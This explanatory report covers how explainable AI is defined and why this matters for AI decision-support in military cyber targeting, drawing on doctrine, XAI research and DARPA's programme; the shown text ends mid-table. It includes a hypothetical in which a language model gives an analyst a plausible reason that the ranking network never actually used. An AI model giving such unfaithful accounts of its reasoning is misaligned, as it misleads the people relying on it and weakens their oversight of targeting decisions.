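# What explainable AI means in military cyber targeting, and why there is no agreed definition

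## Cyber targeting and the AI systems that advise on it

Cyber targeting means choosing which computers, programs, data or online accounts an armed force should act against, and matching a suitable action to each. Intelligence analysts and staff officers do this work, and some armed forces now use artificial intelligence to help them. Much of that help comes from decision-support systems, software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person decides.

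Many people who write about such systems want them to be explainable, so that a commander who acts on a recommendation can understand why the software made it. There is no agreement on what this requires in practice. In *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations*, Maathuis (2022) observed that AI research had no universally agreed definition of explainable AI, and she knew of no earlier attempt to define it for military cyber operations. A useful definition depends largely on what the software gives advice about, so the report first describes the targets and the targeting process.

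### Offensive operations and the three layers of cyberspace

A cyber operation is a military action in or through computer networks. Defensive operations protect a force's own networks, while offensive ones go after targets the force chooses on its own initiative. Definitions differ in how much they cover beyond that. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) includes any action in or through cyberspace that projects power to achieve a military objective. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, prefer a narrower definition: an operation that manipulates, denies, disrupts, alters, degrades or destroys some part of cyberspace for a military advantage. They exclude influence campaigns, which only use networks to carry a message. Their definition is more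 useful for discussing targeting because it names the things an operation can act on.

Those things lie on three layers. The physical network layer is hardware, such as servers, routers, cables and satellites. Every piece has a location and an owner, and planners start from this layer when they work out which law applies. The logical layer consists of code and data, such as operating systems, applications, protocols and network addresses. Its elements need not match the hardware one to one. A single website may run on servers in several places, and one computer may host several virtual machines, each with its own address. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out in *JP 3-12* (2018), the US doctrine for cyberspace operations, that planners may therefore know exactly where a target sits in the logical layer without knowing its physical location. The virtual persona layer consists of the accounts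 and identities through which people and automated processes act online. One person may have several of these, and the members of an organisation may share one.

According to NATO, a cyber operation always involves the logical layer, though its effects may appear on any layer or outside cyberspace. Bombing a server room harms a network but does not count as a cyber operation. To call something a target, an analyst usually has to connect facts from different layers, such as which unit an account belongs to, which address the unit's messages pass through, and which machine that address leads to. Any of these links may be wrong or outdated. Logical elements and personas can change far faster than hardware.

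In a hypothetical case, an AI system recommends a relay server as a target. The server receives traffic from other machines and passes it on, including the messages of an enemy air-defence unit and the traffic of a hospital.

### The targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013) defines a target as a person, place or thing that a force considers acting against to alter or neutralise the function it performs for the adversary. Something can therefore be a target before the force decides to act against it. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2021), explicitly warns that including a target on a list does not make an attack on it lawful. It also counts "virtual entities" as a type of target, alongside facilities, individuals, equipment and organisations.

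US and NATO forces organise targeting as a cycle of six phases. The cycle generally applies to cyber operations too, although the Joint Chiefs require additional review and approval for some of them.

1. Objectives. The commander sets out the end state, the objectives and the effects that would serve them. AI has least to offer here. A language model could search and summarise plans and guidance, but a person has to decide what the operation is for.

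2. Target development. Analysts study the adversary's systems, describe individual candidates, check them and put them in order of priority. Pouw and Pijpers give target analysis and ranking as examples of what decision-support systems do in cyber operations, and it is at this phase that the software would put forward the relay server.

3. Capabilities analysis. Planners match each target with a means of acting on it, then estimate whether the means would work and what else it would affect. Cyber tools often rely on precise conditions, down to the installed version of a program, so software could help by comparing a tool's documented requirements with what intelligence reports show about the target. It could also estimate side effects by mapping which civilian services depend on the same machine.

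4. Decision and assignment of forces. The commander approves the list of targets, adds to it or strikes from it, and may choose a particular way of engaging a target. AI can simulate several courses of action beforehand so that the commander has something to compare.

5. Planning and execution. Units plan in detail, confirm the target's identity once more and act. Conditions change meanwhile, and a monitoring system could alert them that the relay server has acquired new users since the commander approved it.

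6. Assessment. Staff work out what the operation did and whether it advanced the objective, and their findings feed the next round. The evidence may be as simple as a network that no longer answers. It may also lie outside cyberspace: after an attempt to cause a power cut, somebody can look for the lights going out. AI could compare records of a network's state before and after.

Estimating side effects deserves more caution than the other uses. Effects in a network can spread to subordinate, peer or higher-level systems, sometimes through links the planner never saw. *JP 3-12* treats this as a particular hazard of cyber operations because military, corporate and private users share so much infrastructure. In 2021 NATO still called the methods for estimating collateral damage from cyber operations "nascent", so an analyst who doubts an AI system's estimate of what would happen to the hospital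 has no mature manual method to check it against. Sources also differ on where the task belongs in the targeting process. Maathuis's summary, which draws on NATO and US Army doctrine, places collateral damage estimation in target development, whereas the Joint Chiefs put the estimate of effects under capabilities analysis.

The time available to question a recommendation also varies. Deliberate targeting prepares future operations, while dynamic targeting deals with current ones, usually within 24 hours, and leaves much less time for questions. Cyber operations lean towards deliberate targeting because gaining access to a target can take a long time and fleeting targets in cyberspace tend to need coordination across several commands and agencies. An analyst may have days to examine the case for the relay server, unless someone decides to speed up the targeting cycle.

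### Intelligence gain or loss

Monitoring a target may be more useful to a force than disabling it. Planners call this comparison intelligence gain or loss. Suppose an intelligence service reads the air-defence unit's messages as they pass through the relay server. Disabling the server would cut off access to those messages and might alert the enemy that someone had found the server. *JP 3-12* requires this assessment, as far as practicable, before US forces act in networks outside those they protect. Commanders then weigh the risk of the operation against reaching the same objective by other methods. The assessment is harder because other government agencies and allied states work in the same networks, and the staff who want to attack the server may not know who else is monitoring it.

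A model that ranked machines by how much air-defence traffic they carry would place the relay server near the top, but that traffic is also what makes the server worth watching. Secrecy may well prevent anyone from giving the model information about existing surveillance. Without that information, even a perfectly accurate explanation of the model's score would leave the surveillance out, and the reader would have to know that it was missing.

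### What US forces are building

Public evidence about AI in military cyber operations comes mostly from the United States, and most of it concerns plans and budgets. US Cyber Command, which directs the American military's operations in cyberspace, asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" programme in fiscal year 2026, its first dedicated spending on AI. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, the money was for trying out commercial AI, building supporting infrastructure and setting standards for labelling operational data. The request rose to $138 million for fiscal 2027, according to budget documents quoted in Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The command expects to need $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030.

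The command wants to use part of the money to expand "AI enabled target development, automated planning, and mission dependency analysis" for offensive operations, to shorten the targeting cycle and give commanders more options. In the passages that Breaking Defense quotes, the closest term to explainability is "AI assurance", a general term for checking that a system works as intended. It appears among the foundational activities that support all missions.

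General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that the command was already applying AI to collection, detection, exploitation, manoeuvre, and command and control. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement*, added that many of its pilot projects were having operational effects, but did not identify any of them. By September there was still no substantial central programme. A command official quoted by Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, said everyone was doing their own "home brew" thing. Finding out how explainable the command's AI is would therefore mean asking about many small systems, and the answer could change from month to month. The command is building infrastructure that lets operators swap one model for another regardless of vendor or country of origin, so an explanation method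 that depends on the internals of one model may stop working when that model is replaced.

Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then the command's chief AI officer, addressed concerns about civilian targets in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He argued that existing military rules govern the risk and that anyone training a model for a large operation would "know going in about hospitals, schools and so on". He said the command would then test whether the model behaved as intended, and would never release a tool without a human in the loop. This is reassuring about hospitals that appear on a list, but the relay server would not be on one. A person or a model would first have to recognize its importance to the hospital from a pattern of traffic.

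Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of the same enterprise, has given more detail about human checking. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The first agents took on a few jobs, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and the task force has since mapped out a complete Cyber Protection Team, a type of defensive unit, made up of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that it was applying these capabilities to securing, defending and attacking networks, and MeriTalk (2026) quotes him as saying that all the work had a human in the loop for the time being. The agents train in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before they enter the Army's network. Humans check their work and retrain them where necessary. The command then loosens the limits step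 by step, according to Eubank in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). The details he gave are almost all defensive, and he did not say whether the human checkers see only an agent's result or also some reason for it.

Militaries are further along in using AI to advise on targeting outside cyberspace. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that US forces in the 2026 Iran war used AI tools to sift satellite, signals and other data and flag potential targets for commanders.

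### Why a learned model can be opaque

A checker can read a short set of hand-written rules and see why they put the relay server on the list. Developers train many current AI systems on data instead of writing such rules, so nobody writes down why the server should score highly. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large number of internal values, called parameters, until the system's outputs fit the data.

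In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, borrows from computer science a distinction between three kinds of opacity. The first is deliberate concealment, and armed forces will naturally classify how their targeting systems work. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, where people could see inside a system but would not understand it. The third is a mismatch between how the model processes information and how people reason. Sullivan expects military systems to have all three and considers the mismatch the most serious.

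Sullivan discusses concealment and lack of technical knowledge in relation to the general public, but both can also occur inside a headquarters. A legal adviser may lack the clearance to see the intercepted messages that tie the relay server to the air-defence unit. The commander may have the clearance but not know what a model's confidence score means.

The mismatch would remain even for the engineer who built the system and has access to every file. Sullivan gives two reasons. First, an artificial neural network, the type of model behind most recent progress in AI, may have billions of parameters and perform millions of calculations for a single prediction, so nobody can feasibly trace how it gets from data to result. Second, a person who did trace the steps would not understand them, because they do not correspond to concepts or reasons that people use. He quotes a scholar who considers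 such models unintelligible no matter how much mathematics a person knows.

The argument from scale is hard to dispute. The claim that no amount of knowledge would help is stronger, and Sullivan supports it with a quotation but no experiment. Much of the research on explainable AI attempts to show that people can recover at least part of what a model has computed. In any case, the kinds of opacity have different remedies. A security clearance can give people access to concealed information, and training can supply missing knowledge. A force can address the mismatch by choosing a simpler model that people can follow, or by asking for a separate account of what the complicated model did. AI researchers have used the word "explainable" for both.

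## How AI research defines explainability

Research on explanation began well before neural networks dominated AI. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, developers built expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning in medicine, engineering or geology by applying rules people had written. These programs could list the rules they had used to reach a conclusion. Developers wanted the lists for testing and hoped they would win users' trust. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the lists were easy to generate but often hard for developers to interpret. Users understood little of them because the programs' steps did not resemble an expert's thinking. In 1991, Swartout, Paris and Moore proposed redesigning the rules around steps that experts would recognise, but by then the boom in expert systems was nearly over.

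The list of rules was an accurate record of what the program had done, but most users still did not understand the program. Neural networks do not provide even that record, and in 2018 Preece and colleagues saw no prospect of an intelligible trace at the level of artificial neurons.

### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

Many papers of the 2010s called models interpretable without defining the term. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that the term covered several different ideas, which he sorted into two groups.

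One group is about transparency, meaning that a person understands how the model works. Lipton distinguishes three levels of it:

- Simulatability: a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it will always settle on a single solution.

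The other group consists of post-hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has produced its output. Such an explanation may be a sentence, a picture that highlights parts of the input, or a set of similar past cases. It can be useful without showing how the model works.

Lipton uses these distinctions to dispute the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With thousands of inputs, nobody can simulate that calculation, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. Even a single weight can mislead, since vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also accounts for old age. A supplier who calls a target-ranking model "interpretable" therefore conveys very little without stating which definition applies,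 as Lipton wants anyone making such a claim to do.

He also points out that people are not transparent in any of these ways. An analyst who explains why she nominated the relay server is giving a post-hoc explanation, and nobody can check it against what her brain did. This is a fair argument against dismissing post-hoc explanations outright, although a headquarters can at least question the analyst and knows something of her record.

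Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability broadly enough for both groups, as the ability to explain or present something to a person in terms that the person can understand. They admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They argue that people need an explanation when they could not write everything they care about into the problem they gave the machine. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's location is, but they cannot do the same for a goal that the designers left out. A system that ranks servers by air-defence traffic is incomplete in this way, because traffic is only a stand-in for military value and takes no account of the hospital. On this view, a machine that sorts letters by postal code needs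 no explanation, because long use has shown that it works or because its mistakes do little harm.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to measure interpretability instead of relying on "you'll know it when you see it". In the most convincing test, experts do their real task with the explanation. In a less demanding test, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. The least demanding test involves no people and uses a proxy for interpretability, such as how few variables a model has. It works best once experiments with people have validated that kind of model, though Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow it for early-stage methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

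Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, divide systems by what the user can see. In an opaque system, the user cannot see how the input leads to the output, either because the owner keeps this secret or because looking inside would not help. In an interpretable system, the user can study and understand the mathematics that connects the two. A comprehensible system supplies words or images with its output, and the user works out from them how the output relates to the input. Such a system may still be opaque inside, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls this combination a "communicating black box". Doran and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who tells a patient which test results point to a diagnosis but can take a colleague through the technical reasoning.

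Doran and colleagues found neither interpretable nor comprehensible systems sufficient, because both leave the user to work out the explanation, and two analysts with different backgrounds may reach different ones. They reserved the term "truly explainable" for a system that produces the line of reasoning itself. Language models now write such reasoning easily, but Doran and colleagues gave no test for whether it is the reasoning the model actually used.

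The value of their scheme is disputed. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care (2020)*, a survey, considers the distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems unnecessary in practice. It argues that explanations of a model will be less accurate if nobody can see inside it, so a measure of their accuracy already captures the difference. This reasoning holds only where someone measures that accuracy.

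### Fidelity and plausibility

An explanation's accuracy is usually called fidelity or faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many researchers conflate the two or don't say which one they are testing.

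Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's fidelity by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not establish fidelity either. In their example, a system highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answer.

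Because of the problem of fidelity, Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of relying on explanations of black boxes, which are models too complicated for anyone to understand or hidden by their owners. She does not think interpretability can have an all-purpose definition, because it depends on the field. An interpretable model usually has a restricted form. For example, it might use only a few variables, or be built so that its score can only rise as a certain variable rises.

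Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of the black box's behaviour. She argues that such a model cannot be completely faithful, because then it would equal the original and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

An explanation may closely match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin describes a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. The model uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she has worked with. An explanation model that uses race could reproduce these predictions fairly accurately. It would give race as the reason for a defendant's prediction, although the original model never used race. Researchers often measure fidelity by how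 often the two models' outputs agree, and this explanation would score well on that measure.

Rudin rejects as a myth the common objection that simple models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 factors, and she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are about as accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages in tasks such as recognising images. Her argument therefore covers only part of the relay server case. A short set of rules might rank traffic records well because they come as tables with meaningful columns, but intercepted messages and written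 intelligence reports do not come in that form.

Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an explanation always loses something, but they do not reject post-hoc methods. They want researchers to treat fidelity as a matter of degree and to establish when an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. This seems the better response to Rudin's argument from logic, which shows that a simpler account must leave something out, but not that the omission matters to the decision at hand. They are stricter than Rudin about the label "inherently interpretable", which they regard as a claim that needs testing like any other. Researchers once applied it to attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to words, but later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning.

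Some researchers also criticize plausibility as a goal. Lipton warned that developers who try to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are convincing but misleading. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, since a plausible explanation can persuade people even when the model is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the distinction and adds that any check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it, because otherwise almost anything could pass as an explanation.

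### Explanation as an answer to a person

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller did the survey because he thought AI researchers were mostly relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He adopts a definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and uses "explainability" to mean the same thing.

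The finding Miller stresses most is that explanations are contrastive. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. An analyst who asks why the system recommended the relay server could mean two different things. She may want to know why it chose the server instead of the router beside it, and the volume of air-defence traffic may be a complete answer. Or she may want to know why it recommended the server instead of leaving the network alone. She then needs to hear about the commander's objective, which the model may never have received.

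Miller also found that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes out of many, which the explainer chooses based on what the listener already believes. People find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so a confidence score of 91% would be a poor answer to either of the analyst's questions. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it.

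Selection makes explanations usable, but it can conflict with fidelity. Miller suggests that when the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. This might be harmless in an app that encourages exercise, but it would be a bad principle for software that advises a commander on whom to attack.

After reviewing about 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues defined explainability in relation to an audience in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). Their definition begins "Given an audience" and counts an AI as explainable if it supplies details or reasons that make its workings clear, or easy to follow, for that audience. They found the definition used by DARPA, the US defence research agency, incomplete and intended theirs to improve on it. They also treat interpretability as a passive quality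 (how much sense a model makes to an observer) and explainability as an active one (what the model does to clarify its workings).

Under this definition, a system is explainable only to a particular audience. A supplier that has tested explanations only on its own engineers has not shown that legal advisers or commanders would understand them. The definition's weakness is that it requires explanations to be comprehensible but not accurate. Elsewhere in the same paper, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues associate explainability with an interface that is both comprehensible to people and an accurate proxy for the decision-making system.

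### What the standards bodies say

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the two conditions separate. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out its four principles:

1. Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. Meaningful: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
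3. Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST acknowledges that an explanation can satisfy the first principle and still be wrong, uninformative or unintelligible. Adding the second ensures only that the recipient understands the explanation, which may still be false. The third requires an accurate account of how the system reached its answer, but the answer itself may be wrong. The fourth restricts when the system should answer at all. In NIST's example, a bird-identification program given a picture of an apple should reply that it found no bird. A model trained on one country's military networks might similarly need to decline to answer when it encounters another's.

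The newest of these definitions comes from the first edition of TS 6254, a joint technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as a property of an AI system that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". ISO/IEC add in a note that explainability methods may also work by enabling people to interpret the system, so the definition can include Rudin's simple models. "Behaviour" is also a broad term, which ISO/IEC defined in a draft as any observable effect of the decision process, from a single decision to a statistical pattern across all decisions. The definition implies fidelity, since a person given false reasons has not comprehended the real ones, but it sets no minimum level.

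Researchers still disagree about what "explainability" means, even with an agreed standard. In the introduction to TS 6254, ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" and say that they use "explainability" as an umbrella term for practical reasons. Miller uses explainability and interpretability as synonyms, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish them. Rudin argues for building interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)*, a survey, criticizes papers that have "explainability" in the title but are about interpretability, and the reverse.

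"Transparency" is also defined in different ways. Lipton uses it to mean understanding how a model works, while ISO/IEC define it as communicating appropriate information about a system to stakeholders and warn that inappropriate disclosure can breach security. An armed force could meet the ISO/IEC definition while keeping much of a targeting system secret.

### Comparing the definitions

Five questions make the definitions easier to compare: what does an explanation cover, who is it for, which question does it answer, how faithful must it be, and what purpose does it serve?

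| Source | What it covers | For whom | Question | Fidelity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Model, training or single output | Depends on the use | How does the model work, or what else can it tell me? | Varies; post-hoc accounts may mislead | Goals that are hard to formalise |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Model or single output | A human | Open | Not in the definition | Exposing gaps in the stated problem |
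| Doran and colleagues | Route from input to output | The user | How, and ideally why? | No test for comprehensible systems | Trust and accountability |
| Miller | Mainly a single decision | A particular listener | Why this and not that? | Real but selected causes, with exceptions | Learning and shared understanding |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | The model's functioning | A stated audience | Open | Not in the main definition | Depends on the audience |
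| Rudin | The whole model | People in the field concerned | What does the model compute? | Complete | High-stakes decisions and troubleshooting |
| Phillips and colleagues | Output or process | The intended recipient | What supports this output or process? | A separate principle | Trust, and measuring explanations |
| ISO/IEC | Any behaviour of the system | A given audience | What are the reasons? | Implied, with no threshold | Judging trustworthiness |

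Researchers call an explanation global if it describes how a model works in general and local if it concerns a single output. An officer deciding whether to bring a ranking system into service needs a global explanation. A legal adviser reviewing the relay server needs a local one, because a correct description of how the model works in general may not explain its output for that server.

Suppose a neural network ranks the relay server first. A separate language model then writes a sentence for the analyst saying that the server carries an air-defence unit's messages, which intelligence reports confirm. But the network gave the server a high score because its software and network address resembled those of machines that commanders had approved before, and it did not use the traffic. The language model had learned from old target files and supplied the reason that analysts usually give.

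The system has explained its recommendation under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, because the analyst has a reason she finds clear. Doran and colleagues could call the system comprehensible. It meets NIST's principles of explanation and meaningfulness but not accuracy. It also fails ISO/IEC's definition if "the reasons" means the real ones. Miller might accept the sentence as a justification, but the analyst has not learned the cause of the decision. Rudin would object to using a system that needs a separate explanation.

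The sentence is true and gives a good reason to consider the server, so for this one server it may not matter that it doesn't explain the network's ranking. The problem arises when the network later gives a high rank to a machine that has similar software and a similar address but carries no military traffic. The analyst will expect the ranking to reflect traffic because the earlier explanation cited it, and the language model may well write the same sentence again. Rudin distinguishes between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works, and the analyst took an explanation of the world for an explanation of the model.

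### Why the definitions disagree

Preece and colleagues trace the disagreement to four communities that want different things. Developers want to test and debug their systems. Theorists want to understand neural networks for their own sake. Ethicists, among whom the paper counts lawyers, journalists and policymakers, want assurance that a system is fair and that someone can be held accountable. Users want help in deciding whether to act on an output, or in justifying what they did. The first three groups write nearly all the literature.

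Software engineers distinguish between building a system right and building the right system. Preece and colleagues suggest, though they admit they may be overgeneralising, that developers and theorists care more about building the system right and so prefer explanations that draw on a model's inner workings. Users and ethicists care more about what the system does, which post-hoc explanations can often show. In a headquarters, the analyst and the commander are users, the contractor who maintains the model is a developer, and the legal adviser has much in common with the ethicists. All four could ask for an explanation of the relay server's ranking and expect different documents.

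Different interests are only part of the reason. Whether a person understands an explanation is also a separate question from whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Researchers test understanding by studying people and fidelity by experimenting on the model, and an explanation can pass one test and fail the other. If the contractor gave the analyst a complete list of the network's parameters, the list would be perfectly faithful, but she would understand nothing. A definition that requires only one of these properties will therefore include some explanations that a definition based on the other would exclude.

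Preece and colleagues propose combining three layers of explanation in one package. The bottom layer would show developers which internal states of the model led to the output. The middle layer would relate input to output in terms that users understand, and the top layer would address wider concerns about how the system behaves. For a system that identifies gorillas in photographs, the layers might be a map of the pixels that mattered, labels for the gorilla's features on that map, and examples showing that the system does not mistake people for gorillas. Each upper layer has to be linked to the one below, so that the explanation given to users is not merely invented afterwards. The package therefore depends heavily on the bottom layer, and Preece and colleagues do not consider full transparency realistic for anything but small models.

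## DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The US defence research agency DARPA built its Explainable AI programme (XAI) around users, the group that had contributed least to the literature on explanation. DARPA published its call for proposals in August 2016 and funded the research from May 2017 to 2021. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* gives the same dates. Some later papers wrongly say the programme ended in 2018, possibly because the first of its two phases finished that year.

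DARPA expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, according to its guide for bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016). It chose 11, and added another team to study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

### Explainability as an effect on the user

DARPA's *Broad Agency Announcement Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) called for a set of machine learning techniques that would produce more explainable models while keeping their accuracy high. Combined with good explanations, these models were meant to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives the agency's definition: an explainable AI system can explain its rationale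 to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how it will behave in the future. Gunning managed the programme and Aha led its evaluation.

The goal and the definition both depend on how an explanation affects the person using the system. A complete list of a neural network's parameters would therefore not be enough, because it would not help anyone manage the system.

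DARPA wanted users to trust the system "appropriately", which meant knowing when it was likely to be right rather than accepting or rejecting every recommendation. A convincing but false explanation could make an analyst trust a bad recommendation, so this goal gives developers a reason to care about fidelity, although it does not set a standard for it. DARPA also told bidders that an explanation did not need to persuade the user that it was correct, only to give an understandable rationale for the machine's decision.

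The intended user was an expert in the subject but not in machine learning. DARPA planned to test systems on people with average expertise in the subject and did not require developers to adapt explanations to different levels of knowledge. An intelligence analyst fits this description well, but a legal adviser who has to review the analyst's work, or an investigator who reconstructs the decision a year later, fits it less well. By July 2021 the programme was describing a wider range of people. In his presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, the programme's manager, separated developers, end users, and policymakers or regulators, and listed different reasons for each group to want an explanation.

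### The model, the interface and the user

DARPA's design had three parts: an explainable model, an explanation interface, and a user with a task. The model produces a recommendation or an action. The interface presents the reasons in words, pictures or examples, and the user draws on those reasons to do the task. DARPA wanted developers to build the model and the interface together and weighted the two equally when judging proposals.

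According to DARPA, a user of an ordinary machine learning system was left with six questions:

- What were the reasons for this output?
- Why did the system not choose a different one?
- In which situations does it work well?
- In which situations does it go wrong?
- When is it safe to rely on it?
- How can a user put a mistake right?

An analyst looking at the relay server might ask why the system recommended it instead of the router beside it, which is the contrastive kind of question Miller describes. To learn when the system fails, she would need to know its record on other networks, which an explanation of this one recommendation could not tell her. If she knew that the server also carried a hospital's traffic, she would want a way to correct the system. DARPA treated correction as desirable but optional because most machine learning techniques of the time could not support it.

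DARPA suggested three strategies for building the model, and said that others were welcome.

**Deep explanation** changes a neural network, or the way developers train it, so that its internal features are easier to describe. A team led by Raytheon BBN Technologies matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The team's system could then report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

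**Interpretable models** have a structure that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a set of causal relationships. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas worked on models that combine logic with probability. The team's interface let users explore the model and suggest other explanations.

**Model induction** means experimenting on an existing model to infer a simpler, approximate one. Charles River Analytics, a research company, systematically included or removed concepts that people understand and recorded how this changed the original model's output. It built a causal model from the results and turned that into a narrative for the user. The company tried this on a system that detects pedestrians and one that plays an Atari game.

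Some ideas in the solicitation allowed explanations to be only loosely connected to the model. One was to train a second neural network to write explanations without identifying the features the original network used. Another was to use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. The language model that wrote a true but irrelevant sentence about the relay server would fit either description. DARPA offered these as research directions and did not say that such explanations would be good enough for operations.

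The interface was meant to let a user ask for more detail, though DARPA would accept a single explanation if it was good enough. DARPA also expected systems to convey their uncertainty. The psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what happens after the user receives the explanation. According to the team, an explanation changes the user's mental model, her picture of how the system works. A better mental model can improve her performance and help her replace initial trust or mistrust with a more appropriate level of reliance.

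### The two challenge problems

DARPA asked for test problems in two areas, which it called data analytics and autonomy.

The data analytics problem came from intelligence work. Algorithms search large collections of data and recommend items to an analyst, who decides which ones to investigate or report. Many of the recommendations are false alarms. The algorithms can also become less accurate as the world changes, and the analyst has to notice when they do. Developers were to train a system to classify events in a mixture of video, images and other data. In the programme's example, the system finds two trucks performing a loading activity and explains why it recommended the item. DARPA particularly wanted problems in which the explanation would not be obvious from the video alone.

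The autonomy problem concerned a simulated machine such as a drone. Developers would train it by reinforcement learning, that is, learning by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The system would explain its behaviour after a mission, and an operator would decide which future tasks to give it. DARPA wanted explanations of decisions that mattered to the operator and had little interest in low-level motor control.

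Neither problem was about computer networks. The word "cyber" appears in the solicitation only in a standard contract clause about protecting defence information and reporting cyber incidents, and it does not appear in the answers to bidders. DARPA preferred problems like the two it had described, but this was "not a hard requirement" for the first phase, and a team's own test problem did not have to be related to defence. A bidder could therefore have proposed a cyber problem, such as classifying events in public network data.

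Bidders could not have used real targeting files, because DARPA ruled out classified data in both phases, even where the software would remain unclassified. The evaluator would set common problems for the second phase, so a team that began with a cyber problem might have had to move to another subject.

Of the 11 teams, three worked on both areas, three on autonomy alone and five on data analytics alone. The first-phase problems that Gunning and Aha list include answering questions about images, recognising activities in cooking videos, driving simulated cars and playing the strategy game StarCraft II. None involved choosing targets in a network. Researchers from the Army Cyber Institute took part, but their team worked on explaining a simulated drone's behaviour. The experiments therefore did not address the definition's limits for cyber targets.

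### How DARPA planned to measure explanations

Gunning and Aha thought an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient but could not replace experiments with people. DARPA planned to use automatic checks often, online workers perhaps once a month, and more demanding studies with users once a year. It proposed five kinds of measure:

| Measure | What it tests | Example with the relay server |
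|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Whether users find the explanation clear and useful | The analyst rates the explanation |
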